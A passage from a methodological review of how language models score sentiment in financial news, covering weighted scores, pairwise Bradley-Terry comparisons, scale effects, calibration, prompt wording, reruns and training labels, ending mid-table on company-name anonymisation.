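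Reasoning before the answer probably makes the problem worse, because once a model has written out an argument for a 7, it assigns little probability to the other numbers. Licht and colleagues left step-by-step reasoning out of their tests because earlier research found that it can collapse the distribution in this way.

A more basic obstacle is access to token probabilities. In September 2026, Ibrahim and Zaki tested 19 language models through online services for *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) and got usable token probabilities from none of them. Weighting therefore mostly requires an open-weight model, which researchers can run on their own hardware. Partial access may be enough in some cases. OpenAI's service gave Licht and colleagues only the 20 most probable tokens from GPT-4o, and for over 90% of texts that list lacked at least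 one value on the scale. Values outside the top 20 usually have little probability, so omitting them should barely change the score.

### Comparing texts in pairs

Another way to avoid favoured numbers is to stop asking for numbers. The researcher shows the model two texts, asks which is more negative, and repeats this for many pairs. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, then turns the choices into scores. It gives each text $i$ a score $z_i$ and assumes that the probability of choosing text $i$ over text $j$ is

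$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_i} + e^{z_j}}$$

Two texts with equal scores each win half the time. A text whose score is 1 higher wins 73% of the time, and one whose score is 2 higher wins 88%. Software finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

The formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to all of them changes nothing. This removes differences in level between models, but the scores then can't show whether a text is positive or negative. In a sample containing only bad news, the least bad headline would get the highest score. A researcher who needs a zero point would have to add some texts that people have already judged to be neutral.

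Comparing texts in pairs has its own source of bias, because the order and numbering of the two texts affect which one the model chooses. Licht and colleagues therefore presented every pair in four arrangements and averaged the results. In one of their examples, the probability that the model chose a given text was 0.996, 0.301, 0.803 or 0.651 depending on the arrangement, so a single prompt could have favoured either text. The average was 0.688.

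The method also requires many prompts. Cheng and colleagues' headlines form about 9 billion pairs. Comparing each headline with only 20 others, roughly what the human judges did for the advertisements, would involve 1.3 million pairs, or 5.4 million prompts with each pair presented in four arrangements. Scoring the headlines one at a time takes 133,867 prompts.

Comparison scores ranked the texts better than plain numerical answers did, and weighted scores ranked them better still. The table shows the highest rank correlation with the human scores that any of the five models achieved with five labelled examples in the prompt. The last column is for DeBERTa, an older and much smaller language model that Licht and colleagues trained on 2,000 human comparisons.

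| Rank correlation with human scores | Pairs | Weighted scores | DeBERTa, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear about immigration | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Negativity of advertisements | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Grandstanding | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

The advantage of weighted scores is less clear for distances. With Qwen 2.5 72B and five examples, the typical error on the immigration answers was 0.16 for pairs and 0.20 for weighted scores. On grandstanding, it was 0.19 for pairs and 0.29 for weighted scores. Weighting did slightly better only on the advertisements, at 0.17 against 0.19 for pairs. This comparison favours pairs somewhat, because the human reference scores also came from a Bradley-Terry model and probably have a similar distribution.

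The human scores also contain errors. Licht and colleagues picked 60 pairs of immigration answers that the human scores and Qwen's scores ranked in opposite orders, and gave them to four new annotators who didn't know which order came from Qwen. The majority agreed with Qwen's order on 41 pairs and with the human order on one. Two of the annotators had co-written the study, and the sample included only extreme disagreements. Even so, some of the model error in the table is probably noise in the human judgements.

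### Changing the scale

*Change the Number, Change the Answer* tests whether a model's judgement of a text depends on the scale it is given, such as 1 to 5 or −10 to 10. The paper compares 16 scales, which have 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, are signed (with 0 in the middle) or unsigned, and allow decimals or only whole numbers. Five models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8 27B and GLM 5.3 Flash) scored 5,000 film reviews for sentiment, 5,000 online comments for toxicity and 1,700 news sentences for political leaning.

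To compare a score $r$ across scales, the study converts it to a position between 0 and 1, using the scale's minimum $a$ and maximum $b$:

$$z = \frac{r - a}{b - a}$$

The method converts each score to a range from 0 to 1 and divides that range into equal thirds, which for sentiment mean negative, neutral and positive. A mildly positive review might get 1 on a scale from −2 to 2, which converts to 0.75 and counts as positive. On a scale from −10 to 10 the same review might get 3, which converts to 0.65 and counts as neutral.

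| Feature changed | Average shift in score (range = 1) | Texts that changed category |
|---|---|---|
| Decimals or whole numbers | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Number of points | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Signed or unsigned | 0.085 | 20.3% |

These averages cover all three tasks, and sentiment was the most stable. Depending on the feature, 8% to 10% of the film reviews changed category, compared with 13% to 15% of the political sentences and 29% to 40% of the toxicity comments. Part of the difference arises because sentiment has two opposite poles, which suit a signed scale, while toxicity runs from none to a lot. Models put about half of the comments in the most toxic third on signed scales with decimals, but 12% to 22% on unsigned ones, apparently because they used 0 to mean "not toxic" wherever it fell on the scale. A researcher who scores how much fear or uncertainty a news item expresses could run into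 the same problem.

Sentiment labels for financial news may well be less stable than those for film reviews. Most reviews are clearly for or against the film, and only 8% to 27% were in the neutral third, so few were close enough to a boundary for a small shift in score to change their label. Headlines are often milder, and Cheng and colleagues' average scores for the next week and the next month were both in the middle third of the scale.

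Rounding explains some of the movement in scores. On three-point scales, rounding decimals to whole numbers would move a score by about 0.125 on average if the judgements were spread evenly, and the observed shift was 0.146. On 21-point scales, rounding accounts for only about 0.013, but scores moved by 0.078. Changing the number of points on a scale with decimals requires no rounding, because a scale from −1 to 1 can express everything that a scale from −10 to 10 can, but scores still shifted by 0.068 on average.

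Some of the remaining difference is random. The open models ran at a temperature of 1 and the others at their providers' default settings, so a second run on the same scale would also have given somewhat different scores. The figure of 0.10 includes this variation and therefore overstates the effect of the scale by an unknown amount.

Rubrics made no practical difference. For film reviews, the model had to rate the reviewer's evaluation of the film, emotional tone, strength of language and recommendation before giving an overall score. Across the tasks, the average shift with rubrics was within 0.007 of the shift without them. This suggests that the instability arises when the judgement is converted into a number, rather than from uncertainty about what to judge.

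Raising the three open models from their lowest to their highest reasoning level reduced the average shift only slightly, by 0.006 to 0.016. The benefit also wasn't reliable. For Qwen, the share of texts whose category changed with the number of points on the scale rose from 19.1% to 22.0%.

Scores from all five models shifted in response to all three features, Qwen's the most and Gemini's the least. Differences between models accounted for only 2.6% of the variation in how far scores shifted. The models therefore responded similarly to a new scale, but their scores on any one scale could still be far apart, so the choice of model may still matter for sentiment scores.

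### Favoured numbers and unusual ranges

Models differ much more in how they handle unfamiliar scales. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5 mini grade answers to maths, science, coding and writing tasks on 13 numerical ranges. As in sentiment analysis, the model had to turn a judgement into a number. After they converted the grades to a scale from 0 to 100, 14.2% differed by more than 10 points from the grade the model gave the same answer on a scale from 0 to 5.

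Their most extreme ranges show how favoured numbers cause this. On the scale from 0 to 5, the model gave the maximum to 78.9% of the answers. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 7.0 to 58.5% and seldom gave 7.2. A 7.0 on that scale converts to only 80 out of 100, so the answers seem worse. An odd range does no harm if a favoured number lies near its end. On a scale from 1.3 to 2.04, the model often gave 2.0, which converts to 95, and the grades stayed fairly stable.

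Telling the model to give the stated maximum to any fully correct or excellent answer reduced the problem. On the 6.2 to 7.2 scale, the share of grades that were off by more than 10 points fell from 64.8% to 3.2% for a set of maths problems, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% for open-ended requests. Scoring sentiment is more like grading open-ended requests, since there is no answer key for which headlines deserve the maximum.

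Kim and colleagues also tried other models on a scale from 0.74 to 1.48. For Qwen3.7-Plus, 5.3% of the grades moved by more than 10 points compared with the scale from 0 to 5. The share was 12.7% for GPT-5.4, 38.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 99.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers wouldn't choose such a range for sentiment, but the result shows that measured disagreement between models depends partly on the scale. When a new scale changes one model's scores and not another's, the gap between the two models changes as well.

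Some models also avoid the ends of a scale. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet rate drawings of clocks from 0 to 5, as doctors do when they screen for dementia. The models tended to give a 1 where the correct score was 0, and a 4 where it was 5. Showing GPT-5 thirty scored examples that covered the whole scale didn't remove the tendency. Part of the pattern arises because any error at the bottom of a scale has to be upwards, but the best purpose-trained image models in the same test used the extremes about as often as they should have. In the earlier equation, this compression is low responsiveness. On film reviews, though, the models in *Change the Number, Change the Answer* used the middle of the scale somewhat less than people did.

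### Calibration

A confidence level is a model's estimate of how likely its label is to be right, and calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the model is right. If a model is calibrated, about 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

The expected calibration error is the usual measure of how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It sorts the labels into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model labels 60 headlines with 95% confidence and gets 48 right, then labels 40 with 70% confidence and gets 28 right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0, so the error is $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.09$.

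Two well-calibrated models can still disagree. Each could label 80% of a set of headlines correctly, and report 80% confidence, but mislabel different headlines. Calibrated confidence can help identify the labels that need a human check, provided that it is also lower for hard texts than for easy ones.

Confidence can come from the token probabilities or from asking the model to state a number. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that one can be well calibrated when the other isn't. Stated confidence also suffers from heaping, where answers cluster on a few values. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked Qwen3-32B to label 872 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and to state its confidence. It used only eight different values, and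 more than half of its answers were exactly 95%.

Because the stated confidence takes so few values, a researcher has few cut-offs to choose from. One cut-off set aside the least confident 23.6% of the labels and left the rest 97.9% accurate. The next available cut-off, needed to get above 98%, set aside 39.7%. Merdjanovska and colleagues solved this by weighting the digits of the stated confidence by their token probabilities, as a weighted score does with sentiment. This produced at least 630 different values, and researchers then needed to set aside only 28.1% of the labels to reach 98%.

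The weighting made the confidence values finer-grained but no better calibrated. Averaged over four datasets, two of them for sentiment, the calibration error was 0.234 with weighting, 0.235 without it, and 0.283 for the token probability of the label. Random confidence values had a lower error than all three, 0.223, although they contain no information about which labels are right. A low calibration error alone is therefore weak evidence that confidence values are useful.

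Other tests favour token probabilities. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, examined 14 measures, including ratings of emotion in text, and counted a score as correct if it fell within a set distance of the human score. For four small open models, stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.43 to 0.54, compared with 0.18 to 0.23 for the probabilities of the tokens in the score. This definition of "correct" may explain why their result differs from that of Merdjanovska and colleagues. Hitting a narrow band on a 100-point scale is hard, so any signal with lower values will look better calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) makes the general point that the signal that looks better can change with the method of measurement, even for identical answers.

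A model can rank texts well and still be badly calibrated. Of the eight models that Wang and colleagues tested, GPT-5 mini had the highest rank correlation with human scores, at 0.61, but its calibration error was 0.47. Larger models aren't necessarily better calibrated. In *Op-Fed* (2025), which covers transcripts of US central bank meetings, GPT-5's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.20 for detecting opinions and 0.14 for detecting statements about monetary policy. The much smaller GPT-5 nano had errors of 0.13 and 0.06.

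Some recent models do considerably better. Ibrahim and Zaki compared the stated confidence of 19 language models on 15 labelling tasks, such as emotion, humour and politeness. The best, one of Anthropic's Claude models, had a median calibration error of 0.066. They also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for every permitted label instead of text. Its median error was 0.157, lower than that of 16 of the 19 language models. But good calibration on one kind of label evidently doesn't guarantee it on another. On a task about empathy, Jev's error rose to 0.538, and only 38% of the labels it gave with at least 90% confidence were right.

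For financial news the evidence is thinner, and some of it comes from interested parties. *SenseAI* (2026), which introduces a dataset for training financial sentiment models, found essentially no relation between stated confidence and the quality of the labels. Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels for 100,000 news items with the direction of the share price on the same day. Among the tenth of the labels with the most lopsided token probabilities, 64.5% matched the price movement, compared with fewer than half of the least confident labels. The probabilities helped to rank the labels by reliability, even between 0.99 and 0.999, but a label with a probability of 0.99 was far less than 99% likely to match the price movement. Stated confidence was also biased, because GPT-4o gave higher numbers after answering "positive" than after answering "negative", whatever the token probabilities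 were.

With enough human labels, a researcher can correct the confidence afterwards. Wang and colleagues fitted standard corrections on 1,000 labelled texts per dataset, which often cut the calibration error from above 0.40 to below 0.03. Much of this gain came from moving every confidence level close to the average accuracy, which makes the levels well calibrated but nearly useless for telling correct labels from incorrect ones. They recommend temperature scaling, which stretches or shrinks the probabilities without changing their order. However, for the two small models, DeepSeek-R1 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, it left larger errors than the other corrections on both measures they used.

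Discarding labels with low confidence can do more harm than keeping them. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 nano to score about 4,000 sentences from US central bank minutes for how strongly they favoured tight monetary policy, then estimated how that stance varied with inflation. The coefficient was 0.086 with human labels and 0.048 with all the model's labels. When they kept only the sentences with a stated confidence above 90, the coefficient fell to 0.026.

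## How the wording of the prompt and repeated runs change the score

Two researchers can give the same headlines to the same model, on the same scale, and still get different scores because they worded the question differently. The scores should differ if the two questions measure different things, as "Will this news lift the share price?" and "Is this article upbeat?" do. But if the new wording doesn't change what is being measured, as when "classify" is replaced with "categorise", any change in the scores is measurement error.

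### Wording that changes the construct

Prompts for financial news differ in which answers they allow besides positive and negative. Lopez-Lira and Tang's prompt lets the model answer UNKNOWN when the effect is uncertain. A prompt in *Decision Models for Financial NLP* (2026) allows "neutral", defined as news with no clear influence on the share price or with balanced good and bad signals. In *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025), the model answers 1 for bullish, 0 for bearish or NA if the headline has no information relevant to prices, and adds a magnitude from 0 to 1. In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025), the model can only answer P or N.

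If a company reports higher profits but cuts its forecast, UNKNOWN and "neutral" would both be reasonable answers. NA would not, because the news clearly matters for the price. Under the prompt that offers NA, the model therefore has to choose a direction, and its answer can reflect uncertainty only through a small magnitude. If the only options are P and N, the answer can't reflect uncertainty at all.

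Including a neutral option also changes the size of the scores. *CLaC@FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (2026) describes a trading system that scores an article as the probability of "positive" minus the probability of "negative". If a model puts 0.30 on positive, 0.50 on neutral and 0.20 on negative, the score is 0.10. Without the neutral option, and with the other raw numbers unchanged, the probabilities become 0.60 and 0.40 and the score doubles to 0.20. A researcher who keeps only the most probable label would get a score of 1 instead of 0. Scores from models that favour "neutral" more will change more when that option is removed.

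The score also depends on whose viewpoint the prompt specifies, what knowledge it permits and, as Cheng and colleagues' scores showed, the time horizon. The prompt in *Decision Models for Financial NLP* specifies the viewpoint of an investor in the company mentioned and forbids outside knowledge. A model following that prompt should score "Volkswagen to cut 50,000 jobs" without considering what the market expected, even though that information might reverse the answer.

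### Why a small shift can flip a label

With two labels and a temperature of 1, the probability of "positive" depends only on the difference $d$ between the raw numbers for the two labels:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

The label is positive when $d$ is above zero. If a new wording lowers $d$ by 0.2 for every headline, a headline with $d = 0.1$ goes from 52.5% positive to 47.5%, and its label flips. One with $d = 3$ goes from 95.3% to 94.3%, and its label stays positive. The number of flips therefore depends on how many headlines lie near the boundary as well as on the wording. In this example every flip is from positive to negative, so the flips lower the model's level over a large sample instead of canceling out.

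*A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* shows that one instruction can change most of a model's sentiment labels. The model normally labelled 67.6% of news alerts positive, but when the researchers told it to be less optimistic, the share fell to between 0.0% and 0.2%. That instruction was plainly not neutral, but a researcher might well add a milder one, such as "be cautious", without expecting it to change most of the labels.

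### Wording that should make no difference

Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, uses the term inter-prompt reliability for the agreement between the results of prompts that mean the same thing. For each of two tasks, Liu wrote ten formal and ten conversational prompts with the same meaning and ran them at temperature 0 on GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, both since superseded. The tasks, neither of which was sentiment analysis, were sorting 500 questions by the type of answer they call for, such as a person, a place or a number, and grading 1,200 statements for truthfulness on six levels.

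On the questions, GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% depending on the prompt, and Llama's from 39.2% to 75.6%. On average, GPT-4o mini gave about 71% of the questions the same label under two different prompts. It was most accurate when the prompt told it to identify the type of answer expected, and least accurate when the prompt phrased the same request as a question about what someone asking would expect.

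The data only partly support Liu's conclusion that the truthfulness task was more stable because the models could draw on stored facts. The main measure gives partial credit, so if the six grades are evenly spaced, two labels one grade apart count as 80% agreement. When Liu counted only identical labels, pairs of prompts agreed on 46% to 71% of the statements, no better than on the questions. Only the amount of agreement stayed stable from one pair of prompts to the next. Sentiment labels are also ordered, so partial credit could hide many changed labels there too.

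Taking a majority vote over ten prompts raised GPT-4o mini's agreement to about 95%. Some of that gain may come from overlap between the groups, because two groups of ten drawn at random from 20 prompts share five on average. Voting also can't correct an error the model makes under most wordings.

Camuffo and colleagues report larger effects, stating in their abstract that minor design choices can shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points. The prompt experiments behind this range all use the same pair of business model descriptions and measure how the model's preference between them changes over 20 runs per prompt.

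| Change to the prompt | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Founder's viewpoint or environmental activist's | 85.1 |
| Investor's viewpoint or environmental activist's | 69.4 |
| Investor's viewpoint or founder's | 15.8 |
| Backing from Elon Musk or from an unknown person | 13.2 |
| "More likely to succeed" or "better written" | 12.7 |
| Verbs turned into nouns | 16.5 |
| Synonyms | 3.2 (not significant) |

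The 85-point end of the range comes from changing the role while still asking which business is more likely to succeed. The literal answer shouldn't depend on who is judging, but the model may have answered which business an activist would prefer. The 12-point end comes from two other changes that do more than reword the prompt. One asks about writing quality instead of success, and the other adds a famous backer, which is arguably real evidence that a business will succeed.

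The last two rows are the better test of neutral wording. They come from a set of five versions of the same question, where rearranging the clauses also moved the result 8 to 28 points from the other versions. So a neutral rewording can change the result a lot or hardly at all, and the abstract's range leaves out the smallest effects. The experiments used only one pair of businesses, so they can't show how many labels would change in a large collection of texts.

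*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) used yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts each. It tested 64 versions of each prompt, made by including or omitting six components, such as the role, the definition of the topic and the classification rules. Not all of these changes are neutral, because omitting the definition makes it less clear what the model should label. In the studies where people agreed relatively well, two randomly chosen prompts led OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B to give a text different labels 4% of the time when all three human coders had agreed on the text, and 17% of the time when they had not.

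Five of the other six models showed the same pattern, as expected if rewording mainly flips texts near the boundary between two labels. The exception was Mistral 7B, which changed its answer on 19% of the texts that people agreed about and 17% of the rest, so its instability does little to identify ambiguous texts.

Some of the sensitivity in published tests comes from prompts that barely state the task. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared bare prompts with ones that state the task and list the labels, for film-review sentiment and six other tasks. Under the bare prompts, Llama 3.1 8B gave the label words probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-31}$. The model was about to output something else, and the choice between "positive" and "negative" depended on comparing these tiny probabilities. Adding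 two labelled examples per category was the most consistent remedy.

Overall findings can also stay the same when the prompt is reworded, if few texts are near the boundary between two labels. In *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025), most news articles about science were labeled positive under several prompts and models. Articles rated as mostly neutral were the smallest group, so a slight shift in scoring would probably have changed few labels.

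### The same facts in a different frame

The text being scored can also be worded differently without changing its meaning. For the CFA Institute's *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026), researchers sent each of nine OpenAI models 900 prompts covering ten hypothetical investment scenarios, presenting the same financial information positively or negatively. In one test, a firm was described as either keeping 77% of its clients or losing 23%, according to EconoTimes' *CFA Study Finds Prompt Framing Alters Some AI Investment Scores* (2026).

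Framing most strongly and consistently affected assessments of client retention and of drawdown, the fall in an investment's value from its peak. Its effects were weaker or less consistent in the other scenarios, which included credit defaults, concentration risk, stress tests and portfolio performance. It would therefore overstate the result to say that framing changes a model's judgement in general.

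Whether a framing effect is an error depends on what the sentiment score is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure tone, a headline about lost clients should get a more negative score than one about retained clients. If it is meant to measure the effect on the share price, the two headlines should get the same score, because they report the same news. A model with a strong framing effect would then partly measure who wrote the headline, since a company's press release will usually favour the flattering version.

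Defining framing bias in the prompt did little to reduce it. Having a person rewrite the prompt to present both the positive and the negative version worked best. Using a separate model to detect and rewrite biased prompts also worked in most cases. Presenting both versions makes sense for a price judgement, but in a sentiment task it would remove the tone being scored.

The CFA Institute tested only one company's models, and framing effects may shrink over time. Auburn University's *Testing how AI makes investment related decisions* (2026) reports that newer model versions were less susceptible to framing but more averse to losses.

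### Repeated runs

At temperature 0 a rerun should give the same label, even if the model rated another label almost as likely. For example, a model choosing between two labels might give three headlines a 51%, 70% and 99% probability of being positive. At temperature 0 it labels all three positive every time. At temperature 1, the chance that ten runs include both labels is 99.8% for the first headline, 97% for the second and 10% for the third.

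Even at temperature 0, the probabilities can change between runs. A computer rounds the results of its calculations, and the rounding can depend on the hardware and on which other requests it is processing at the same time. Camuffo and colleagues sent GPT-4o the same prompt 100 times, and the probability of choosing business A ranged from 0.68 to 0.92. The spread persisted at temperature 0. All of these probabilities give the label A, so someone who recorded only the labels would have seen no change. If the probabilities had varied this much around 0.5, the label would have changed between runs.

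Researchers who run a model on their own hardware can remove most of the variation between repeated runs. *Who Should Be on the Panel?* (2026) used a local model set up so that a reply did not depend on other requests, and runs weeks apart gave identical replies in over 99.8% of calls. Users of a hosted model can't control whether other requests affect a reply, and the provider may also update the model.

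The best available figures on repeated runs with financial documents concern the outlook for a share, which is not the same as sentiment. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 read company disclosures and estimate the probability that the news pointed to a bearish, neutral or bullish next quarter. In *Flippin' heck*, Klement (2026) describes these answers as buy, hold or sell recommendations, but the prompt explicitly ruled out a full investment recommendation.

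When the models reread the same text, the most probable outlook changed for 7.0% of quarterly filings and 5.7% of earnings calls, averaged over the two models. Klement puts Gemini's rates at about 11% and 9%, which implies only 2% to 3% for Claude. Two single readings differed about 10% of the time. The main figures are lower, presumably because they average three readings. Summarising the document first changed the outlook much more often, for 31.5% of filings and 24.9% of calls with a basic prompt for a 20-point summary.

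Rerunning the same prompt can badly understate how easily a label changes. Nakamura and colleagues also ran seven models ten times each with a fixed prompt at temperature 1. The table shows the results for texts on which the human coders disagreed. The figures for prompt wording cover only the studies where people agreed relatively well, while the rerun figures cover all 14 studies.

| Model | Chance that two prompts give different labels | Texts whose label changed within ten reruns |
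|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 16.5% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.1% | 30.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 17.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 13.7% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15.7% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.1% | 1.9% |

The models were about equally sensitive to the wording of the prompt, but how often their labels changed when the same prompt was rerun differed by a factor of 20. Qwen2.5 7B almost never changed its label on a rerun, yet its label changed between two different prompts on about one disputed text in six. Overconfidence is the likely reason. If a model gives "yes" a 99.9% probability under one wording and "no" a 99.9% probability under another, no realistic number of reruns will show that its answer depends on the wording.

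Reruns can still help rule out noise as the cause of a disagreement between models. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026), three models traded on the same announcement in four batches. When they traded, Mistral always bought and Qwen always sold, while Llama's split between buying and selling varied across batches. The disagreement between Mistral and Qwen was clearly systematic, at least for that announcement.

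### When one wording affects models differently

Studies that compare models usually give them all the same prompt, to keep the comparison fair. This works only if the prompt affects every model equally. Write the level of model $m$ under prompt $p$ as

$$a_{mp} = \alpha_m + \beta_p + \gamma_{mp}$$

where $\alpha_m$ belongs to the model, $\beta_p$ is the prompt's effect on all models, and $\gamma_{mp}$ is its extra effect on this model. The gap between models A and B is then

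$$a_{Ap} - a_{Bp} = (\alpha_A - \alpha_B) + (\gamma_{Ap} - \gamma_{Bp})$$

Comparing two models under the same prompt cancels the shared prompt effect $\beta_p$, but not the prompt's extra effects on each model. If models A and B average 0.10 and 0.30 under one prompt and 0.20 and 0.22 under an equivalent one, a study using the first prompt will report a gap of 0.20, while a study using the second will report a gap of 0.02.

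Several experiments suggest that the wording of the prompt has a substantial effect. In tests by Pecher and colleagues, fuller instructions often raised accuracy, but they lowered it for Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 2 13B on film-review sentiment. The drop occurred mostly in versions of the models that weren't trained to follow instructions, which few researchers would choose for labelling. Camuffo and colleagues asked three models whether business A was better than business B. GPT-4o mini almost always answered no when the options were yes and no, but leaned towards yes when it used a five-point scale or gave a probability. The answers from o4-mini were fairly consistent across the formats.

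In Liu's results, formal prompts were about 4 percentage points more accurate than conversational ones for both models, so the average effect of style would cancel in a comparison between them. The effects of the best and worst prompts would not cancel, because GPT-4o mini did best with a formal prompt and worst with a conversational one, while Llama did the opposite. GPT-4o mini was 14 points more accurate than Llama on average, but the gap between either model's best and worst prompts was larger than that.

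None of these experiments directly tests whether the same rewording pushes two current models' sentiment scores for financial news in opposite directions. Until one does, a gap measured with one prompt shows only how the models differ under that prompt. Researchers can check whether the gap holds for other wordings by writing several equivalent prompts before seeing any scores and reporting the gap for each.

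## How training shapes what a model reads as positive or negative

Two models can label the same text differently because they learned from different examples. In a classifier such as FinBERT, the definition of "positive" comes from the labelled examples it was trained on. A prompted general model has no single definition like this, so it is harder to trace how training influences its labels.

### Labels from people and labels from prices

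FinBERT's labels come mainly from Financial PhraseBank, which Malo, Takala and colleagues (2013) describe in *Good Debt or Bad Debt*. Annotators judged each sentence as an investor would, using only the information in the sentence and not what they knew about the company. The paper describes "profit was 10 million" as neutral and a dramatic increase in profit as positive, so a large number isn't good news unless it has gone up. *Reasoning or Overthinking* notes that the labels record only expectations and include no data on what share prices did.

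A share price can move differently from what annotators expect. One PhraseBank sentence reports that a company's half-year net loss widened from €2.3 million to €4.8 million. The annotators labelled it negative, but *FinMarBa* (Lefort, Benhamou and colleagues, 2025) points out that the share price rose the next day.

Kirtac and Germano (2024), in *Sentiment trading with large language models*, took their labels from prices instead. Their sample has 965,375 US news articles from 2010 to 2023. For each article, they added up the share's return minus the market's return on the day of publication and the next two days. The label was 1 if the total was above zero and 0 otherwise. They then trained BERT and OPT, a 2022 language model from Meta, to predict the label.

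Under this rule, an article is labelled positive if the share falls 1% while the market falls 3%. There is no neutral label, so even a notice about the date of an annual meeting has to be positive or negative. Anything else that moves the share in those three days also affects the label. The score is best read as an estimate of how likely the share is to beat the market, and it may have little to do with tone. OPT predicted the direction of returns correctly for 74.4% of the test articles, but Kirtac and Germano split the articles at random. The training and test sets could therefore each contain an article about the same company from the same week, with nearly the same label, which is a form of training leakage.

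Summary statistics don't show which definition a model learned. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.48 for BERT, 0.53 for OPT and 0.51 for FinBERT, with almost identical standard deviations. FinBERT's average lies between those of the two models trained on returns, even though people labeled its training data.

Lefort and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison of the two kinds of label by training BERT on price-based labels with the same settings as FinBERT. They labelled 61,252 market headlines by the next day's price change in the assets concerned. They counted a change above the 60th percentile of the previous five years as positive and one below the 30th as negative.

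| Label | PhraseBank | FinMarBa | Expected from the cut-offs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 28.1% | 42.1% | 40% |
| Neutral | 59.4% | 26.5% | 30% |
| Negative | 12.5% | 31.4% | 30% |

Lefort and colleagues regard the higher proportion of positive labels as a sign of quality, because stock prices tend to rise over time. But their cut-offs would produce nearly the same proportions on randomly chosen days, as the last column shows. With a cut-off at the 70th percentile instead of the 60th, about 30% of the labels would be positive, and a model trained on them would probably have a lower level. The comparison with FinBERT also doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the texts differ too. PhraseBank consists largely of northern European company news, while GPT-4 extracted the FinMarBa headlines from Bloomberg's daily market summaries.

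Twitter-roBERTa, a RoBERTa classifier of the kind Jayanetti used for the Khayelitsha tweets, learned another definition of positive and negative. People labeled its training tweets without considering an investor's perspective. A dry accounting sentence about a wider loss doesn't resemble an angry tweet, so this classifier might well label it "neutral" where FinBERT labels it "negative".

A definition of positive and negative learned from one kind of news can fail on another. In *Not All News Is Equal*, Paredes Amorin, Python and Weisser (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen3 model on five sets of sentiment labels, including PhraseBank and tweets, and applied it to news about aluminium. When they traded monthly on the sentiment, the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, was 0.81 for all Reuters headlines but −0.07 for headlines about supply disruptions. A fire at a smelter is bad news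 for its owner but tends to raise the price of aluminium, so a model trained mostly on company news could easily get the direction wrong. Paredes Amorin and colleagues also suggest that markets may react to disruptions too quickly for a monthly strategy.

### Models with no single target

A general model first learns to predict text, and its developer then trains it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. The text it learns from includes film reviews, analysts' reports and angry posts, where "positive" has different senses, so the prompt has to specify which one the researcher wants.

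*Evaluating Financial Sentiment Analysis with Annotators Instruction Assisted Prompting* (2025) gave language models the same written instructions that human annotators had followed when labelling posts from WallStreetBets, an online forum for share traders. The models' labels matched the annotators' far better than they had without the instructions. Some apparent misreadings on a benchmark may therefore occur because the model wasn't told how the annotators defined each label.

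Every prompt leaves some questions open, such as whether job cuts are good news. The model's answer then depends on associations from training, which may differ between models. That could be one reason the providers in Cheng and colleagues' study labelled the same kinds of cause differently. Associations with particular companies are easier to study, because a researcher can remove or change the name without altering the rest of the text.

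### What a company's name adds

Whether a company's name should affect the score depends on what the score is meant to measure. *Anonymization and Information Loss* gives the example of a firm that lays off 10,000 employees. At a struggling retailer, the layoffs suggest deeper trouble, while at a very profitable technology company they may suggest cost discipline. A score for the effect on the share price should reflect that difference. A score for tone, or one that follows the PhraseBank instructions, should be the same for both companies.

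The first large test was *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, in which Glasserman and Lin distinguished two ways a company's name can affect a headline's score. One is look-ahead bias, where the model has learned what happened to the share after the headline. The other is what they call the distraction effect, where general associations with the company interfere with the reading of the news. They replaced the company's name, and the names of up to 20 of its products and services, with "Blahblahblah". GPT-3.5 then scored both versions of 129,431 headlines collected from the web and 181,908 Thomson Reuters headlines about large companies. For each version, they simulated buying shares with good scores and betting against those with bad ones.

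| Headlines and period | Daily return with names | Daily return without names | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
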